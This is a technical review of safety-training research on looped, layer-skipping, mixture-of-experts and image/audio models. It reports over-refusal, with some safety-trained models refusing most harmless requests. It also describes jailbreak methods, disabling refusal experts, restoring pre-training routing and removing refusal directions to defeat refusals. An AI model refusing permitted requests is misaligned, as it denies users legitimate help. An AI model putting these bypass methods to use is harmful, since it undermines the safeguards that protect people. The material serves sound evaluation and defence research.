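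Wang and colleagues tested the parts by removing them one at a time, using Ouro-1.4B and one set of requests. Harmful compliance under attack rose from 4.40% to 20.83% without the penalty on individual responses, to 15.35% without the separate adjustments for each loop, and to 7.69% without the bridge. Telling the model which responses were unsafe therefore helped most, and this has nothing to do with depth. The result supports the view that LoopDPO's weakness was its loss rather than training at several depths. Nobody has yet combined the response penalty with plain random-depth training, which would show whether the other parts are necessary.

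SafeBridge would probably do worse against an attacker who targeted it than its figures suggest. The researchers built each attack once and reused it on every trained version, so they never searched for attacks on SafeBridge itself. On Ouro-2.6B, harmful compliance under one attack method was 24.25% when they counted a request as broken if any of the attacks built at the four depths worked. SafeBridge also refused more harmless requests than DPO. At four loops, it refused 14.1% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult over-refusal test, compared with 4.4% after DPO.

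### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should first find out which depths the service can reach. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the earliest-exiting gate setting that Azizi and colleagues tried still used about 2.4 loops on average, so the model's one-loop results matter mainly if an operator can fix the loop count. A model that skips layers may need separate tests for reading the prompt and writing the reply. FlexiDepth refused 27.6% of harmless XSTest requests when it read the prompt with every layer on and then skipped layers while writing, compared with 7.2% when every layer stayed on throughout.

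The reviewer should then send the same harmful and harmless requests at each of those depths, in the numbers worked out earlier for separate settings. Harmful compliance should be reported with over-refusal and task accuracy, because a model that refuses everything or is broken can look safe. It helps to give compliance both as a share of all replies and as a share of the coherent ones. If the two figures lead to different conclusions, people should read a sample of the replies. All of this is still necessary when a probe detects harm at every depth.

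Adversarial tests should also cover every depth the model can run at, and each depth should face attacks built at other depths as well as its own. If the developer repairs the model, the reviewer needs new attacks built against the repaired version.

When a developer has added routers or adapters to an existing model, the reviewer should run the same tests on the original model. The reviewer can then switch all the layers back on in the new version. If refusal returns, the problem is in the skipped path, and the developer can change the routing or the adapters' training data. Otherwise, something else has changed, and the developer should investigate that first. Comparing the total computation per reply will also show whether the shallow version saves any on the requests that matter.

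Some depths may not be worth repairing. With three loops instead of four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking uses a quarter less computation, complies with 5.4% of plain harmful requests instead of 3.8%, and does no worse at maths. An operator could set three loops as the minimum for that model if adversarial tests gave no worse results at three loops than at four.

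## Checking mixture-of-experts models

Unlike a model that skips layers, a mixture-of-experts model runs the same number of layers for every token. But its router picks different experts for different tokens, so safety training reaches some experts far more than others. This would matter if refusal depended on a few experts, or if training had only taught the router to send harmful requests to experts that already produce refusals. Researchers have found some evidence of both in small and medium-sized open models, but they disagree about which experts a developer should train.

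### What an expert learns from safety data

For each token, the router picks experts and gives each one a weight g. During training, each picked expert receives gδ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output, and the other experts receive nothing. What an expert learns from the safety data therefore depends on how often the router picks it for that data and how much weight it gets.

OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that appears in several of these studies, routes each token to 8 of the 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. Out of a million safety tokens, the average expert processes 125,000, but an expert that the router picks for 0.1% of them processes only 1,000.

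During capability training, developers usually limit this kind of imbalance with a load-balancing loss. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, write it as

α Σ f_j P_j, summed over all experts j,

where f_j is the share of tokens that go to expert j, P_j is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the loss. The loss is lowest when the router spreads tokens evenly. Qiu and colleagues trained small models from scratch to pick 16 of 64 experts. Judging by the entropy of the router's choices, it spread tokens about as widely as if it had used 58 experts equally. Without the loss, the equivalent figure was 29.

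However, the loss balances expert use across the training data as a whole, not within each subject. Safety examples are a narrow sample, so they can largely miss an expert that capability training used heavily, which leaves the states it produces capability-only. Such an expert is more of a concern than one that rarely runs, because the model relies on it for ordinary work. It may still do no harm. The attention steps run for every token and receive safety training whichever experts the router picks, and they may be enough to produce a refusal.

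### Does refusal depend on a few experts?

In *SAFEX*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) looked for the most important experts by comparing plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions of them. They drew repeated samples of each kind, counted how often the router picked each expert, and kept only the experts that were among the most often picked in every sample. They treated experts picked often for the plain requests but not for the jailbreaks as candidates for controlling refusal, then disabled them by setting their router scores to minus infinity.

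| Model | Experts disabled | Share of routed experts | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 0.20% | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 5 of 1,440 | 0.35% | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat | 5 of 1,728 | 0.29% | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 2 of 256 | 0.78% | 70.8% | 51.2% |

A drop of about 20 points is large for so few experts. The choice of experts also matters. When Lai and colleagues picked 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B without the repeated sampling, disabling them lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points.

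But Qwen3-30B-A3B still refused nearly 72% of harmful requests with the 12 experts disabled, so most of its refusals don't depend on them. Lai and colleagues report refusal rates, but not harmful compliance or performance on ordinary tasks. Disabling frequently used experts could damage a model generally, and garbled replies would also lower the refusal rate.

They also argue that mixture-of-experts models are easier to jailbreak. Jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by 48.4 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but by only 27.8 points for Qwen3-32B, which has no experts. This comparison can't isolate the effect of experts, because Qwen3-32B also uses about ten times as many parameters for each token.

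*MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts that process safety questions with those that process general ones. A few experts did much of the processing in both cases, but the safety questions used a narrower set. This difference may have little to do with safety, because general questions cover many subjects. Questions about tax law alone might also use a narrow set of experts. A fair comparison would include several collections of harmless questions, each on one subject.

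Sun and colleagues also disabled experts at random, a control that Lai and colleagues' experiment lacked. In most settings, disabling the busiest safety experts did more damage than disabling random ones. But on Strata, a set of difficult jailbreaks, disabling random experts also made Qwen3-30B-A3B much less safe. Some of the loss of safety in such experiments therefore probably comes from general damage to the model.

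#### Differences between designs

The number and size of a model's experts may affect how concentrated its safety routing is. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) recorded the router's choices for the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. For each expert, they calculated how much more often the router picked it for one kind of prompt than for the other. They measured the entropy of these differences, which is low when a few experts account for most of the total difference.

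| Model | Experts picked per layer | Entropy, top-ranked expert only | Entropy, all picked experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 3.17 | 3.15 |

Routing was less concentrated in Mixtral than in OLMoE. Marbut and colleagues suggest that when a model has a few large experts, each one has to handle many kinds of input. *SAFEX* loosely supports this, since the two experts it identified in Mixtral were a larger share of that model's experts than the 12 it identified in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

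Most of the gap between Mixtral and OLMoE disappears when we count every expert the router picks. With a longer system prompt about safety, both models score 3.15. Counting only the top-ranked expert leaves out a lot. In GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, the top-ranked expert gets only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. A reviewer should count every expert the router picks and test with the system prompt the service will use.

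Even accurate information about which experts a model uses may not show which ones affect refusal. Marbut and colleagues estimated how strongly each expert's output affected refusal and compared this with the expert's difference in routing. The correlation ranged from −0.35 to 0.32 across models and system prompts. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in which experts with large routing differences affected refusal more than randomly chosen ones.

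### Restoring the original routing

When all of a model's weights can change, safety training can succeed in more than one way. Experts that used to help with harmful requests can learn to refuse, or the router can learn to send those requests to experts that already do. The training loss falls either way. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call the routing solution an "alignment shortcut". They tested for it in OLMoE in four steps:

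1. They gave the original model a set of jailbreak prompts and recorded which experts it picked at every layer while it read them.
2. They fine-tuned all the weights of a copy to refuse such prompts.
3. They gave the fine-tuned copy the same prompts and forced it to use the recorded experts while reading. The copy then wrote its reply with its own routing.
4. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the replies, and compared the share that were harmless with the share when the copy used its own routing throughout.

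They did the same with a model repaired by their own method, RASA, which trains only selected experts and then adjusts the router. The prompts came from three types of attack: FlipAttack scrambles the text, DeepInception hides the request in nested stories, and Persuasion rewrites it as a persuasive appeal. These are the shares of harmless replies:

| Attack | Original model | Full fine-tuning, own routing | Full fine-tuning, original routing | RASA, own routing | RASA, original routing |
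|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the original routing removed between 51% and 73% of the gains from full fine-tuning. The rest remained, so full fine-tuning also changed how the model behaves on its original routes. Liang and colleagues found a similar drop of about 40 points in Mixtral.

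The researchers imposed the old routing, which someone typing a prompt can't do, so the test shows that refusal depends on routing but not how often refusal fails on real requests. The test also combines new weights with old routes, and the model was never trained with that combination. A general breakdown is unlikely to explain the failures, because garbled replies would probably count as harmless. But refusal may be easier to disturb than other behaviour, as it was in some looped models.

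The comparison with RASA is uneven because full fine-tuning had changed the routing of these prompts five to nine times as much as RASA had. These changes were measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ. Restoring the original routing therefore disturbed the RASA model much less. A fairer comparison would change the routing in both models by the same amount.

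The fully fine-tuned model also refused between 72% and 100% of the harmless requests in XSTest, depending on the attack it had trained on, and its accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 62% to between 1% and 37%. Its near-perfect safety came largely from refusing almost everything. Liang and colleagues' results don't show whether a model that also trained on harmless requests would depend on routing as much. Anyone who repeats the test should also send harmless requests through the restored routing, to see whether it makes the model less likely to refuse in general.

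#### Evidence from inputs that people could send

People who can edit a model's routing can often remove its refusals, but most users can only send text. Liang and colleagues tested something closer to a text-only attack by searching for strings that would make OLMoE comply while avoiding the experts that RASA had repaired. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. This supports the idea that full fine-tuning left weaknesses that a prompt could exploit, although finding the strings required access to the weights.

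Sun and colleagues' results suggest that full fine-tuning doesn't always leave a model dependent on its routing. They tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite with an attack that changes the router's choices token by token to find a combination that produces harmful output. The attack never succeeded after ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the whole model, but it succeeded 22.73% of the time after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also updated all the weights.

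### Repairing the experts that jailbreaks use

RASA starts from pairs of prompts. Each pair contains a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that works. For each expert, Liang and colleagues calculate

Δ = share of jailbreaks that activate the expert − share of plain requests that activate it.

RASA scores each expert by subtracting the share of plain requests that activate it from the share of jailbreaks that do, so an expert activated by 30% of jailbreaks and 10% of plain requests scores 0.2. It then freezes the router and trains the highest-scoring experts so that the model refuses the jailbreaks. Next, it freezes the experts and trains the router so that its average routing for the jailbreaks matches that for the plain requests. It alternates these two training stages for three rounds.

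To check that these experts were responsible for the repair, Liang and colleagues returned them to their original weights in the repaired OLMoE, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The share of harmless replies fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Liang and colleagues call this a test of necessity, but RASA trained only the selected experts and the router, so undoing the changes to those experts was bound to remove much of the repair, and most of the random experts had probably never changed.

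Copying only the repaired experts into the original model tests whether they are sufficient to make it safer. This raised harmless replies from 10% to 74%, which is 71% of the full gain, so the repair is mostly in the experts and not in the router.

Neither test shows that these were the right experts to train. When Liang and colleagues trained random experts instead, the model resisted the attack it had trained on just as well. The advantage of their selection appears in over-refusal. These are the shares of harmless XSTest requests that each version refused:

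| Model and attack used in training | Original | RASA | Random experts | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, FlipAttack | 17% | 12% | 34% | 72% |
| OLMoE, DeepInception | 17% | 12% | 84% | 100% |
| OLMoE, Persuasion | 17% | 24% | 93% | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, FlipAttack | 5% | 12% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepInception | 5% | 9% | 60% | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Persuasion | 5% | 16% | 59% | 97% |

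Training on all three attacks brought over-refusal to 24% in both models. This was a large increase for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had refused only 5% of these requests before.

Much of the selection's success may come from which layers the experts are in. Liang and colleagues describe it as 10–15% of the experts in each layer, but by their count for OLMoE, 86–96% of the selected experts are in the first four layers. RASA selected between 234 and 265 different experts over the course of training. The first four layers contain 256 experts, so RASA must have trained at least 79% of them. Training every expert in the first four layers might work about as well, and would be a better control than choosing experts at random from the whole model.

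RASA also needs a wide range of attacks in training. After training on FlipAttack alone, OLMoE gave harmless replies to only 18% of DeepInception prompts and 20% of Persuasion prompts. Training on all three attacks raised every rate to at least 98%, or at least 93% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies. The same model gave harmless replies to 87–99% of new harmful requests from another benchmark, but these used the same three types of attack.

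### Training experts that can absorb the change

Sun and colleagues ask which experts can learn to refuse without damaging the rest of the model, rather than which experts attacks activate. In their experiments, training experts that rarely process safety questions did more damage to the model's other abilities, although these experts might seem ideal because they have so much to learn. The researchers offer two explanations for this.

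The first concerns the router, which has to start sending harmful requests to experts it normally ignores. For a small change Δφ in the router's weights, the change in its probabilities is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Δφᵀ F Δφ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the probabilities are to the weights. For an expert with probability p, this sensitivity is at most proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. Producing a change of at least δ² therefore requires

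‖Δφ‖ ≥ δ√(2/(Cp)),

where C is a constant. The minimum is ten times as large for an expert with a probability of 0.01% as for one with 1%. The bound applies only to small changes, and a large change in the router's weights need not do much harm. It also depends on the expert's highest probability for any input, so an expert that is rare overall but common for some requests may be easy to reach.

Their other explanation is that rarely used experts are fragile. If training changes an expert's weights by Δθ, the expected increase in the loss on ordinary tasks is at most

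½ ‖Δθ‖² pΛ,

where p is now the expert's average use and Λ measures how sharply the loss rises when its weights change. On its own, a smaller p makes the expert safer to change, because fewer tokens use it. Sun and colleagues assume that Λ grows faster than p shrinks. If Λ is proportional to 1/p², the bound grows as 1/p. If it is proportional to 1/√p, the bound shrinks along with p and rare experts are the safest to train. The mathematics can't settle which is true, so the case for avoiding these experts rests on the experiments.

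#### How MESA chooses experts and adjusts the router

The busiest safety experts are cheap to train but have less left to learn. Sun and colleagues therefore advise developers to "avoid saturated heads and fragile tails" of the ranking by use. Their method, MESA, gives each expert a cost of

C = 1/[(f + a)(100 − f)²],

where f is its position in the ranking, from 0 for the busiest to 100 for the least used. With a = 20, their setting for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the cost is lowest a fifth of the way down. It is only 1.3 times as high at the very top but 23 times as high nine-tenths of the way down. The formula mainly steers training away from rarely used experts.

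MESA then uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. It looks for an allocation π of safety work that minimizes

Σ π_i C_i + ε KL(π‖P),

where P is how often the model already uses each expert, and ε controls how strongly the solution stays close to P. Before the algorithm rescales the totals, each expert gets an allocation proportional to P_i exp(−C_i/ε). If two experts have the same cost and one handles twice as many tokens, it gets twice as much. MESA trains the experts with the largest allocations, which are 15% of the total in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

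For safety questions, MESA gives the router a target that shifts probability towards lower-cost experts. For ordinary questions, it sets all the costs to zero, which makes the original routing the best solution. The router therefore learns to change its choices only for safety questions.

#### Results

The table gives the share of safe replies on WildJailbreak and accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, safe replies | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, maths | Qwen3-30B-A3B, safe replies | Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths |
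|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.40% | 55.95% | 75.30% | 96.66% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 77.70% | 16.15% | 95.00% | 65.58% |
| GRPO | 44.10% | 59.06% | 94.40% | 96.36% |
| Router only | 60.20% | 52.90% | 84.40% | 82.03% |
| All experts | 83.00% | 8.33% | 88.45% | 31.23% |
| Selected experts | 76.15% | 51.48% | 92.10% | 36.69% |
| Selected experts and router, without routing targets | 83.05% | 61.00% | 92.40% | 49.20% |
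| Full MESA | 90.90% | 66.11% | 97.65% | 96.44% |

(The paper's introduction gives 90.90% as the result on Strata, but its tables consistently list it under WildJailbreak. The Strata result was 95.00%.)

MESA clearly did best on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where ordinary fine-tuning ruined the model's maths ability. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO came close to MESA on both measures while updating all the weights. A developer can therefore train all the weights of some mixture-of-experts models for safety without losing maths ability.

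The effect of choosing which experts to train also differs between the models. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training only the selected experts preserved most of the maths ability that training all of them destroyed. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same choice raised maths accuracy only from 31% to 37%, while the routing targets had a much larger effect, raising it from 49% to 96%.

Sun and colleagues used tests of maths, coding and general knowledge to check whether MESA weakened other abilities. With MESA, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored about 6 points lower on one coding test and 5 points lower on a set of hard science questions. None of these tests measures over-refusal, so some of the gain in safe replies could come from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

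### Which experts should a developer train?

RASA trains experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often, while MESA trains experts that are used fairly often and should be changeable with little disruption. RASA needs working jailbreaks and a model that already refuses the same requests without the jailbreak. MESA needs neither, so it is less likely to overfit to particular attacks. But it deliberately changes how the model routes safety questions, so the model's refusals might depend on the new routing. Sun and colleagues tested this by disabling experts and altering the router's choices, and MESA held up well. Restoring the original routing would be a more direct test.

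The RASA and MESA groups both tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, but with different attacks and judges, so their results don't show which method is better. To find out, researchers could train the same model on the same data several times, changing only which experts they train: those that RASA selects, those that MESA selects, all the experts in the first few layers, and a random set. Every version should have the same limits on routing changes and the same tests for over-refusal. If the versions performed alike, the choice of experts would hardly matter.

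Current evidence favours controlling the router over any particular choice of experts. Routing targets accounted for most of MESA's advantage in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In one of Liang and colleagues' OLMoE experiments, leaving out RASA's router stage raised over-refusal by 12 points. Qiu and colleagues offer weaker support. When they fine-tuned OLMoE on general instructions, its replies were least harmful on average when they trained the whole model at first and then froze the router. But the differences were small, one classifier flagged slightly more replies on one of the three test sets, and DeepSeek-MoE's results hardly changed regardless of what they froze.

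### Running the checks on larger models

A reviewer with access to the router can record which experts the safety data activate, then look for harmful requests that rely heavily on the others. Requests in code or in a less common language are good candidates. If the model complies with these more often than with requests that use well-covered experts, the gap in the safety data may be causing real failures. Unlike restored routing, this test uses only the model's own routing. The two sets of requests should be similar in subject and difficulty, because unusual requests may be harder to refuse for other reasons.

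Restoring the original routing after safety training is still a useful check, and it requires no further training. The reviewer needs versions of the model from before and after safety training, and should run both harmful and harmless requests through the restored routing. An outside reviewer of a closed model usually can't see the router's choices and can only compare replies across many kinds of request.

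It is unclear how far these findings apply to frontier models. The largest model in the experiments above is Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has more than eight times as many. Liang and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test RASA on models the size of DeepSeek-V3. Sun and colleagues tested MESA on models with 16 and 30 billion parameters. They warn that larger models may respond differently to safety training, and that the curvature calculations behind their theory become impractical for larger models. A developer could still record routes and compare replies on a frontier model, even without knowing which experts would be best to train.

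## Checking added images, audio and video

Users of a multimodal model can choose to attach a picture to a request or speak it aloud, whereas they can't choose which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. Their choice may put the model in states that the developer's safety data doesn't cover. Recent models usually refuse when the words of a request make the harm plain, whether typed or spoken. They are much less reliable when the harm is in a picture or a voice, or when they have to reply with something other than text.

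### Two ways to add a modality

The usual way to add images to a language model, which LLaVA-1.5 follows, is to attach a separately trained encoder after the language model has been trained. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) define the alternative, a natively multimodal model, as one that learns from all its modalities from the beginning, without a pretrained language model or encoder. In the simplest version, early fusion, a single linear layer turns image patches into vectors, and one transformer processes them together with the text. After training 457 models, Shukor and colleagues found no inherent advantage in keeping a separate image encoder. They measured how well the models predicted data but did not measure how safely they behaved.

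The labels are less clear-cut in practice. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses "late fusion" to mean multimodal training that continues from a text-only model, so the term describes when multimodal training starts, not whether the model has an encoder. The model in *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) fits neither label neatly, because its developers mixed images into the training data from the first step but took the image encoder from Qwen3-VL and kept it frozen at first. A reviewer learns more by asking which parts the developer trained, on what data, and in what order than by asking whether a model is native.

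Adding images after safety training should leave different gaps than training on text and images jointly before it. If a developer attaches an image encoder to a language model that has already had text-only safety training, the model's internal states for requests with images have had capability training at most, and no safety training. Refusal then works on those requests only if their states are similar enough to the states for text. Any image, even a blank one, could therefore weaken refusal, and moving the states back to where text would have put them should restore it. In a jointly trained model, text and images already share the same layers when safety training starts, so a blank image should matter less. But if the safety examples are all text, neither kind of model has been trained to refuse requests whose harm is in the image.

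### An image that should not matter

Early tests supported the first prediction. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,110 harmful requests that made sense without a picture, each paired with a harmless picture. The model answered 1.91% of the requests unsafely with text alone, 56.87% with a blank image and 61.53% with the paired pictures, so the presence of an image mattered much more than its content.

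Liu and colleagues suspected that the image moved the model's internal states away from the region where its language model had learned to refuse. When they plotted the states in two dimensions, requests with images formed a separate cluster from requests without. That is weak evidence on its own, since a model that can see has to represent an image somehow. A better test was to undo the shift. They replaced the state h of the last token at each layer with

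h + α(h_text − h_blank),

where h_text is the state for the same request without an image, h_blank is the state for the request with a meaningless image, and α sets the strength of the correction. (A later equation in the paper subtracts this difference instead of adding it, which would push the state the wrong way.) They calculated the difference either separately for each request or once for a whole dataset, and compared both versions with fine-tuning on VLGuard, a dataset of images and text made for safety training.

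| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe replies, original image | Unsafe replies, blank image | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.53% | 56.87% | 68.03% |
| Correction, one for the dataset | 5.41% | 3.60% | 65.89% |
| Correction, one per request | 3.15% | 1.24% | 66.14% |
| VLGuard mixed into ordinary training | 2.03% | 0.00% | 69.28% |
| VLGuard after ordinary training | 0.23% | 0.11% | 67.32% |

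The correction shows that LLaVA-1.5 still had its refusal behaviour and that a change in its states could bring it back. It is weaker evidence about why the behaviour went missing. When the image is blank and α is 1, h and h_blank are the same, so the formula returns h_text and the model should act much as it does with text alone. On a second set of requests, written as jailbreaks, the correction cut unsafe replies to 4.55%, well below the 12.73% for text alone, so it did more than restore text behaviour and may have made the model more cautious in general.

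VLGuard worked at least as well and closed this gap with little or no loss of accuracy. The drawback appears when requests are harmless.

#### Both kinds of refusal move together

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, repeated the blank-image test on 17 newer and older open models. Some have a reasoning mode, which the researchers tested both on and off, for a total of 22 configurations. They sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. If H is the share of harmful requests a model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, two numbers summarize its behaviour:

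d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The first number measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The second is the refusal threshold, and a lower value means that the model refuses more of everything.

| Model | Harmless refused, text | Harmless refused, blank image | Harmful refused, text | Harmful refused, blank image |
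|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B without VLGuard | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with VLGuard | 56.8% | 71.9% | 87.2% | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 43.6% | 20.2% | 93.9% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3% | 77.6% | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8% | 27.8% | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 40.9% | 45.3% | 92.7% | 91.6% |

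For LLaVA-1.5 without VLGuard, the blank image raises c from about 0.25 to 1.10 but barely changes d′, from 1.11 to 1.12. The model separates harmful from harmless requests as well as before, but refuses fewer of both. Liu and colleagues counted only harmful requests, so in their data the general drop in refusals would have looked like damage to safety in particular.

The blank image made ten of the 22 configurations stricter and seven looser. It had no clear effect on the threshold in the other five, four of which belong to Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B. This counts against the idea that refusal fades as states move away from text. The states do move, but the shift can increase refusals as easily as reduce them. The two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B share an architecture but moved in opposite directions by almost the same amount, so the direction must depend on how the developers trained them.

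In 19 of the 22 configurations, Zhang and colleagues placed the image after the request. A language model reads from left to right, so the image could not have changed how the model processed the words before it, yet the refusal threshold clearly shifted in 14 of the 19. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as a blank canvas. In 11 of 15 configurations, filler text of the same length had a much smaller effect or the opposite effect. The image therefore seems to act late, on the decision to refuse or answer, rather than on how the model understands the request.

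VLGuard made the model refuse more harmless requests. Even without an image, the model refused 56.8% of them with VLGuard and 20.9% without it (second row of the table). These requests were written to sound risky, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites a similar result for a much newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, whose refusal rate for harmless requests on MOSSBench rose from 21.0% to 95.0% with VLGuard.

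### Does joint training close the gap?

The most direct comparison of the two methods comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They tested six models made by attaching an image encoder to a language model and four that their developers released as natively multimodal. Some requests were harmful in their wording. Others used one neutral question, which asked for detailed steps to carry out the activity in the picture, so that only the picture made the request harmful. These are average refusal rates, with the range across models in brackets:

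| Where the harm is | Six adapted models | Four natively multimodal models |
|---|---|---|
| In the typed request, no image | 92% (86–98%) | 93% (79–100%) |
| In the typed request, blank image | 93% (85–99%) | 92% (72–98%) |
| In words printed in the picture | 87% (72–98%) | 89% (62–100%) |
| In what the picture shows | 68% (55–89%) | 61% (10–93%) |

Joint training made no visible difference in any row. Refusal depended on where the harm appeared. Both groups refused typed requests reliably, did nearly as well when they could read the harmful words in the picture, and did much worse when they had to recognize a harmful scene.

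The comparison covers only ten entries, and two of the four native ones are the ordinary and thinking versions of Qwen3.5-9B, which refused 93.4% and 50.8% of harmful scenes. That difference is six times as large as the one between the native and added groups, so whatever separates the two versions matters more here than whether image input was native or added. The lowest refusal rate, 10.4%, came from GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which was also the weakest of the ten on typed requests.

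Li and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that produce refusals by fixing individual neurons at their usual values for safe requests and checking whether the model became less likely to refuse. For harmful text, they found an average of 88 such neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and fixing all of them at once lowered refusal with every kind of image. For harmful pictures, they found between zero and nine, and fixing those had no consistent effect. The pattern was the same in both groups. This fits the results in the table, because printed words can trigger the mechanism for text once the model has read them, while a photograph of the same activity has to trigger refusal in some less direct way.

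Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request and not on the image, which Zhang and colleagues call incorrect. But both studies found that a blank image made Qwen3-VL-2B refuse more harmful requests, by 10 points in Li and colleagues' study and 7 in Zhang and colleagues'. The typed requests in Li and colleagues' test were so plainly harmful that most models refused over 90% of them. A moderate change in the refusal threshold has little effect on such requests but much more on borderline ones. The blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's refusals by less than 2 points on harmful requests and by 27 on harmless ones.

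These comparisons don't isolate the effect of joint training, because the models also differ in their data, size and safety training. Researchers could train two models on the same text and images, one with images from the start and the other with images added at the end, then give both the same text-only safety training. Shukor and colleagues have shown that training such pairs is feasible at up to 4 billion active parameters. If adding a blank image to prompts reduced refusals more in the model that got images at the end, the order of training would itself be a risk.

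### Spoken requests

Speech should be an easier case than pictures, since it carries the same words as text. Many audio models attach a speech encoder to a language model that has already had safety training, so a refusal of a spoken request might come from the encoder or the language model. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested this by removing, at different points in five models, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. They measured the effect on a margin that is higher when the reply's first word is more likely to begin a refusal than an answer.

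In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction in the 16th of the language model's 28 layers lowered the margin by 7.10, while removing the corresponding direction where the speech enters lowered it by 0.013. Foo and Lee then worked out the direction from typed requests alone, and removing it while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect. For speech, the model was evidently using the refusal mechanism that its language model had learned from text.

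The size of the effect depends on which harmless requests are used for comparison. The original harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so part of the difference between them was phrasing. With naturally worded harmless requests, the drop at layer 16 was 1.79 instead of 7.10, though still far larger than at layer 8. The margin also predicts behaviour imperfectly. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's, which also receives a written transcript of the speech.

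*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions taken from text also work for images and video, although they can make the model more likely to refuse harmless inputs. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), further training on harmless audio was enough to suppress refusal, although the model could still detect harm. Safety test results from before the last round of audio training may therefore no longer hold at release.

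#### What carries over from text

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight versions of commercial and open models responded to the same requests when typed and when spoken. Refusal of plainly harmful requests carried over well to speech. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of them in English text and 92.1% in clean speech, and no other model's refusal rate fell much.

The Gemini models protected passwords, account numbers and other credentials less well in speech than in text. When users asked Gemini 3 Pro to repeat, format, save or pass on a credential, it did so 23.9% of the time in text, 77.7% in clean speech and 81.2% in speech with varied voices and background noise. Most other models revealed credentials about as often in both forms, but only because they protected them so little in text. The benchmark is strict, since it counts reading a person's own account number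 back to them as a leak, which is not always harmful. Still, Gemini 3 Pro treated typed and spoken requests differently, and a developer who tested only text would miss this.

Wang and colleagues also wrote requests that are safe for most people but not for the person speaking. In one, a child's voice asks how to drill holes in a wall. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request of this kind directly, and the best audio model, Gemini 3 Flash, took the child into account 49.3% of the time. The strongest of three text models did so 92.5% of the time when the prompt stated that the speaker was a child. The audio models had been reminded that the voice and background might matter. Leading models could usually identify the speaker as a child when asked, so the problem is mostly that they didn't act on what they heard.

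The safety data have a gap here that more text would not obviously fill. A typed request doesn't carry a speaker's tone or age, or any background noise, so a model trained to refuse in text has had to respond to them only when someone described them in words.

### Combining images, video and speech

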